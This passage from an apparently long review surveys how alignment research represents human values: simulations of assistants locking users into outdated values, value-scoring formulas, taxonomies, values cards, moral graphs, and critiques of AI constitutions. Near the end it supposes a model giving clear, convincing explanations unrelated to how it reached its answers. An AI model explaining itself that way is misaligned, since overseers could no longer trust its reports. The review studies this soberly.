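| 0 | 20 steps | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 37% |

In the simulation, people with strongly influential assistants were still poorly adapted 120 steps after a large shock. Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped and connect this to "value lock-in". The equations suggest a milder effect after a single shock, because the gap keeps shrinking, though slowly. If conditions keep changing, the gap is permanent.

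People in the model stop using an assistant when its estimate differs too much from their values. At these settings, that difference under steady change is ten steps' worth of movement, however strong the assistant's influence. A user can therefore fall far behind the world without noticing anything wrong with her assistant, which the paper calls a "trust trap". An assistant that learns faster does less harm. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24 when α is 0.1.

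Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, more influence always increases the combined error of user and assistant. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, because an assistant that knows nothing about E and can only pull people towards the past could hardly help them adapt. The model therefore covers how AI might hold back change, but not assistants that persuade people of something new. Faster learning, the remedy the model supports, would not help Bob, because the assistant would update its estimate to match a conspiracy theorist.

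The model also treats E as the best values to have. If a society were becoming crueller, E would move towards cruelty, and people who kept their old values would lose utility. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but their utility function counts all such resistance as failure to adapt.

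## Values as taxonomies, cards and written principles

A list of 60 numbers, like the one Tomašev and colleagues use for each person's values, can record that someone's values have changed, but not what they care about or why. Other researchers try to keep more of that content by attaching values to facts a program can check, writing down what people attend to when they choose, or giving a language model a document to follow. Most of these methods still produce a number before the machine acts, so it matters how much of the content is left by then.

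### Scoring a rule by a value

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, ask how far a rule, such as a tax, serves a value, such as equality. They model the world as states connected by actions. For a given person and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that gives how much she prefers state s′ to state s as far as that value is concerned. A rule changes where actions lead. Its alignment with the value is the average preference over every step of every path that the rule makes possible:

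alignment = (sum of Prf over all steps of all paths) / (total number of steps).

There may be too many paths to check, so in practice they sample paths of a fixed length.

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 9. The possible rules are no tax, a flat tax of a third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains.

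On one reading of equality, inequality is the gap between the players' total winnings divided by the larger total, and Prf is the amount by which a step reduces it. Suppose that both players start with nothing and cooperate in the first game, and only one of them cooperates in the second:

| Tax | Totals after game 1 | Totals after game 2 | Final inequality | Average Prf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 6 | 6 and 15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
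| Flat | 4 and 4 | 4 and 10 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Progressive | 3 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 0.57 | −0.29 |

The flat tax makes no difference because it shrinks both players' winnings by the same proportion. Sierra and colleagues found the same ranking when they sampled 20,000 paths of ten games, with one player always making the same move and the other choosing at random.

They also define three other readings of equality, the last of which counts only the player's own winnings. For a player who always cooperates, the progressive tax ranks first on the strict reading and last on the selfish one. Two people who say they value equality could use the functions to find out that they mean different things by it.

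On the strict reading, rises and falls in inequality along a path cancel out, so the measure depends only on the start and the end. A society that began equal, was very unequal for a generation and then became equal again would get the same score as one that was equal throughout, though most people who value equality would care about the unequal generation. Sierra and colleagues also accept that judging values by their consequences eventually commits them to values that share a common measure, a commitment Raz and Chang would reject.

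The model can't represent a change of values, because Prf doesn't depend on time. If a player moves from the strict reading to the selfish one, the designer has to replace one function with the other. This changes the best tax, and nothing in the model justifies trusting the new function over the old.

### A taxonomy of fairness

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, represent a value as a diagram that runs from a general idea down to conditions a program can check. A value taxonomy is

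V = (N, E, I),

where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows from each idea to more specific versions of it, and I gives the importance of each node, in their example from −1 for a value someone opposes to 1 for one of the greatest importance. Some of the nodes at the bottom are "properties", which are the checkable conditions. The importance of any idea must be an average of the importance of the nodes directly below it.

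The example was developed with users of uHelp, an app for asking one's social network for help with everyday tasks. For a group of single parents, fairness meant balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. A group of volunteers who support older people rejected this, because older members often need help and can't offer it. For them, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy places both ideas under "fairness", each with its own properties.

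To measure how well a group's behaviour fits its values, Osman and d'Inverno suggest a simple formula:

alignment = (sum of importance × degree of satisfaction, over all properties) / (number of properties).

Suppose that give and take has an importance of 1 and the group satisfies it to degree 0.5, while even workloads have an importance of 0.5 and the group satisfies them to degree 0.9. The alignment is

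(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

This number is hard to interpret. A group that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties instead of their total importance. Adding a third property with zero importance would lower the score from 0.475 to 0.317, even though nothing anyone cares about had changed. Dividing by total importance would solve both problems and give 0.63. It would not solve the deeper problem that a high enough score on workloads can make up for a bad score on give and take. The taxonomy separates the two ideas, but the last step combines their scores using fixed weights, as the weighted sum of marks did with physics and clarity.

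The example also contains a mistake that shows why the meaning test is useful. The rule, in words, is that members should not ask for help more often than they offer it, but the formula requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1. Someone who asks for help ten times and offers it twice has a ratio of 5, and so counts as fair. The conference version, *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), has the same formula. The mistake is easy to fix, and a careful reader can find it in a single line, but it would be harder to find among the millions of weights of a neural network that had learned it from data.

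When values change, people add nodes to the taxonomy or change the importance of existing nodes in a particular context. The volunteers set the importance of give and take to 0 and of even workloads to 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno then imagine that the single parents see the new idea, like it, and give the two ideas 0.8 and 0.7. The revised taxonomy is more informative than a new reward function in a DR-MDP, because a reader can distinguish a new understanding of fairness from a loss of interest in fairness.

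But the volunteers and the single parents are different groups, so the volunteers' taxonomy isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. The single parents do change their minds in the story, but the taxonomy, like Pettigrew's weighted sum, doesn't record what caused the change.

The taxonomy can also hide decisions, because the people affected agree on the ideas but engineers define the properties. Osman and d'Inverno are applying the model at a hospital in Barcelona, where the doctors they consulted ranked justice above avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and doing good. If an engineer then defined justice as equal waiting times, the doctors' ranking would apply to something they might never have discussed.

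### From strong evaluation to values cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start from what a person notices when she makes a choice rather than from words like "fairness", which they consider too vague to guide a machine.

The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In a 1977 essay he argued that people don't just want some things more than others. They also judge their options as noble or base, or as profound or superficial. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. Klingefjord and his co-authors turn it into a data format in several steps:

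1. Following Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, you need it to be open, but that isn't something you cherish. A room quiet enough for an intimate conversation may be.
2. They replace "criteria" with "attentional policies", meaning the things a person pays attention to when she chooses.
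3. They keep only the constitutive policies, which are those she regards as part of living well.
4. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

A values card gives such a set a title and a short summary. For example, a member of the hiring committee who values patience might have a card that lists "pauses in which a pupil can think" and "moments when the teacher notices who is lost". He also needs to know whether the applicant can start in September, but that wouldn't be on the card.

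Cards can separate values that share a name. For example, the paper divides honesty into three cards. On one, a person attends to the limits of her evidence, on another to how others might misunderstand him, and on the third to whether her words fit who she really is.

A card lists what to look for in an option but leaves out the contrast between noble and base that made the evaluation strong in Taylor's sense. The format also can't record a belief that something is simply wrong. If a participant writes that abortion is murder, the interviewing chatbot treats this as a slogan and asks about her own choices. That is a sensible way to get past political slogans, but someone can believe after careful thought that abortion kills a person, and this belief is neither a slogan nor a habit of attention.

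The one interview published in full shows how this can go wrong. The participant began with roughly this view of abortion. The chatbot eventually produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it on condition that the user was a Christian, because she thought it wrong to encourage any other faith. When the chatbot assured her that the card applied only to her own conversations, she agreed but repeated her condition, which the card leaves out. The assurance was also misleading, since the study was collecting values to guide ChatGPT's answers to everyone.

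### The moral graph

A stack of cards can't tell a machine which value to follow when several apply. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask people which values are wiser. On their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B. This could be because A clarifies what was really important about B, an idea they take from Taylor, or because A balances B against other values, an idea they take from Chang. A moral graph is then

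G = (S, C, U, V, E).

S contains the scenarios a model might face, C the morally important contexts within them, U the participants, V the values cards, and E the edges. Each edge runs from one value to another that people consider wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

They tested the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages to ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old boy behave when he refuses to do his homework, or a user asks which weapons the 6 January rioters used. GPT-4, which ran the interviews, produced a card for 97% of participants.

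GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three of them and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an edge between the two values. The final graph had 85 values, 100 edges and only one small cycle.

The researchers used PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, to find the winning value in each context. A value scores higher for beating one that has itself beaten others. Suppose people find A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D have each beaten one value, so a simple count of wins would give a tie. With PageRank's usual settings, B, A and D score in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57, so D wins.

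About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, 75% gained respect for the other participants, and 70% learned something about other people's values. In two comparison studies, each with 300 people, participants voted on one another's written statements. The moral graph did better on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. Participants were also about as likely to approve of values from other scenarios as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2%), which suggests that the cards aren't tied to one situation.

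The researchers also looked at expertise, using 60 interviews in which someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. As they added more edges, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

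The paper gives two descriptions of another figure, 89%, that don't quite match. An appendix describes it as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own. In the fuller account, participants saw their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. A participant could agree with that and still think the winning value was less wise than their own.

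### Does "wiser" describe a change in values?

By the paper's definition, wisdom depends on what a person no longer needs after learning something. Researchers would have to follow people while their values changed to observe this. The participants typically spent about 15 minutes on the whole process and judged imaginary people. An edge therefore shows that participants agreed a change would be an improvement, not that anyone has made the change.

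The stories may also have influenced the agreement, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that this makes the result vulnerable to the model's biases. They could check for this by writing each story in both directions. In the parenting scenario, participants thought that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser. The reverse story could describe a parent who relied on curiosity, saw that his son never finished anything, and came to appreciate discipline. If majorities approved of both stories, the edge would measure how persuasively the stories were written.

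Unlike the DR-MDP, the graph uses other people's judgement about whether a change is an improvement. After his conversion, Bob would say that conspiracy theories had made him wiser, but most people would disagree, so no edge would lead to his new outlook. This protects him only while most people remain unconverted. In a society that accepted slavery, most people might have seen no gain in wisdom when someone came to oppose it.

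The graph also covers only some kinds of change. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish a gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", in which someone decides that a different thing matters. Moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family is a shift in focus, so it gets no edge. In Ammann's terms, the graph can represent refining a value but not replacing it. It could include Callard's music student, who comes to hear what she was missing, but not Pettigrew's Blandine, who loses interest in music and turns to physics. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations, which would be better evidence of how values change.

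They had not yet trained a model on the graph. One method they propose is to identify the context of a conversation, look up the winning card, rate possible responses by how well they follow it, and train the model on the ratings in the usual way. The card would then affect the model only through those ratings.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, whose authors include all three creators of the moral graph, places it in a wider programme of "thick models of value". In philosophy, a thick concept is one like "cruel", which both describes and evaluates, whereas "bad" is thin because it only evaluates. The paper wants representations of value that meet three requirements, and argues that utilities and unstructured text both struggle with them:

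| Requirement | Problem with utilities | Problem with unstructured text |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish values from cravings, fads and social pressure | Compulsive scrolling looks like a preference for the app | Slogans, or the AI's own suggestions, can pass for a person's values |
| Represent shared values and norms | Bowing in greeting looks like a private taste for bowing | Groups agree on statements too vague to apply, such as that AI should be fun |
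| Apply values to new cases | An ordering contains no reasons | "Be helpful" fits several responses to the same request |

The paper illustrates the last problem with a hypothetical student who asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps her pass, refusing helps her learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both, so an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle which response is right.

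The paper describes four ways to add structure. Designers can require values to have a certain format, as with the cards. They can accept a norm only if a community practises it. They can check whether a value or norm serves its purpose, for example by asking whether people could justify it to one another. Or they can require each new value to improve on an old one, as in the moral graph.

The comparison is to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its topic. This keeps the approach open to many ways of life, but it also means the format can't exclude bad values. A committee member who thinks hiring men upholds the school's traditions could write a card about it, and might sincerely regard those traditions as part of living well.

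The contrast with plain text is also less sharp than the paper suggests, because a values card is itself text that a language model has to interpret. Under the winning side of the parenting comparison, ChatGPT should look for moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. This still leaves some room for interpretation, though less than "be helpful" does.

The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and says there are few implementations. Its most developed example is the moral graph. It also cites a framework in which artificial agents infer a community's norms from collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain, and work on contractualist reasoning that uses limited computation. Its larger ideas, such as AI intermediaries that would pay companies according to how much their customers flourish, remain proposals.

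### Do written constitutions make the mathematics unnecessary?

AI companies have mostly chosen the kind of text that *Full-Stack Alignment* criticises. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. In the original form of constitutional training, a language model uses the written principles to compare possible responses, and developers train on those comparisons rather than on human comparisons alone.

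Written principles can easily express much of what a reward function cannot. They can require a system to keep its promises, treat like cases alike, and return the choice to the committee when neither candidate is better, and nobody has to check whether these requirements satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Constitutions have also become more detailed. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues criticised them as short lists of high-level principles. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) draws on an analysis that divides Anthropic's 2026 constitution into 211 values.

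*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that a fixed constitution has the same basic fault as a fixed reward function. The argument combines three philosophical problems. First, facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Second, some values conflict and have no common measure. Third, widespread use of AI changes the world, so words like "consent" in a constitution come to mean something different from what its writers intended.

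Researchers have partial solutions to each problem, but Spizzirri thinks the solutions undermine one another. For example, a designer can respect conflicting values by using several separate objectives, but this assumes that each objective keeps its meaning. He says the trap arises when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs.

The gap between facts and values is the weakest of the three problems when the target is a constitution, because its principles already state what the system ought to do. Spizzirri replies that the gap returns in training, where a model learns which responses count as compliant rather than what the principles mean. But this is a doubt about whether the model has understood the principles, and a teacher could have the same doubt about a pupil.

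Spizzirri's point about conflict is stronger. A constitution that lists helpfulness and harmlessness as goals doesn't settle what a model should do when they conflict. Training then settles it through weights that even the designers can't interpret. However, the open-ended system he prefers would also have to act when values conflict. He says it would decide case by case and could revise its decisions later. A model that reads a constitution and reasons about each case can at least decide case by case.

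His most interesting problem is that the meanings of value words can change. Suppose a company trains a model to be transparent by rewarding clear explanations, and the model later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean that an explanation is clear or that it accurately describes the model's reasoning, and the original training didn't distinguish the two. Written principles have some advantage over numbers here, because a model that understands the word could recognise that a convincing false explanation isn't transparent, whereas a reward for clarity would only increase.

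Spizzirri doesn't think regularly revising the constitution would solve the problem. He calls the result "a fresher dead snapshot", because the target still stays fixed between revisions. He wants systems that can revise their own moral concepts through continuing contact with people. But laws also stay fixed between amendments, and courts still apply them to new situations. A system that rewrote its own concepts would also be harder to check, since someone would have to distinguish moral learning from the kind of change that happened to Bob. Spizzirri acknowledges this risk. He also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool, and he doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail.

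Wang raises a more mathematical objection. Whatever a constitution contains, training adjusts the model to reduce a single number, the loss, and so settles trade-offs between values before anyone uses the model. *VC-Soup* (2026), which presents a method for aligning language models with several values, does this explicitly. It gives each value its own reward function and combines the rewards into one objective with another function. The paper also reports that training for different values pushes a model's parameters in incompatible directions, so simply merging the results makes alignment worse.

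The best reply to Wang is that the loss ranks responses, not the options they are about. Suppose a model can answer "Carla", "Beth" or "neither is better", and the committee's verdict in the training data is "neither is better". The loss, calculated like a reward model's penalty, is 0.11 if the model gave that answer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the probability was 10%. Reducing this single number teaches the model to leave Carla and Beth unranked.

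The reply works only when the model can return the choice to the user. Suppose the committee asks it to write to a rejected applicant, and the letter can be frank or gentle. If neither letter is better, the model still has to write one, and its training will have favoured one style. It could offer both drafts, but a system that did this with every sentence would be useless. Wang's objection therefore remains strong for the many small choices a model makes whenever it writes.

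A model can also reason about a value conflict when it arises, so that the reward doesn't have to settle every conflict in advance. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) studies this kind of reasoning, using prompts that each involve only two conflicting values. It leaves conflicts among more than two values, and a formal comparison with changing the reward, to later work.

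Designers could go further and rely entirely on the model's understanding of a word like "wise". Klingefjord and colleagues accept that this might work, but object that nobody would then know which values the model was following, or whether these were the best available or merely an average of those in its training data.

To test whether a model follows its constitution, researchers have to make the values precise again. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) treats values as a connected system and measures how training a model towards one value shifts the others. Testing each principle separately could miss these side effects. For example, training a model to respect users' autonomy more might make it less concerned about their safety.

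*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* turns the constitution back into a list. It keeps only values that are concrete, have a clear contrast and can be evaluated in a single episode. After duplicates were removed, 66 of the original 211 values remained. The paper also builds a taxonomy from a larger set of values, based on 266 that an earlier study found in Claude's conversations with users. This taxonomy helped predict how training on the constitution's values would generalise. Using single episodes makes testing practical, but it can exclude values that show only over time, such as keeping a promise made in an earlier conversation.
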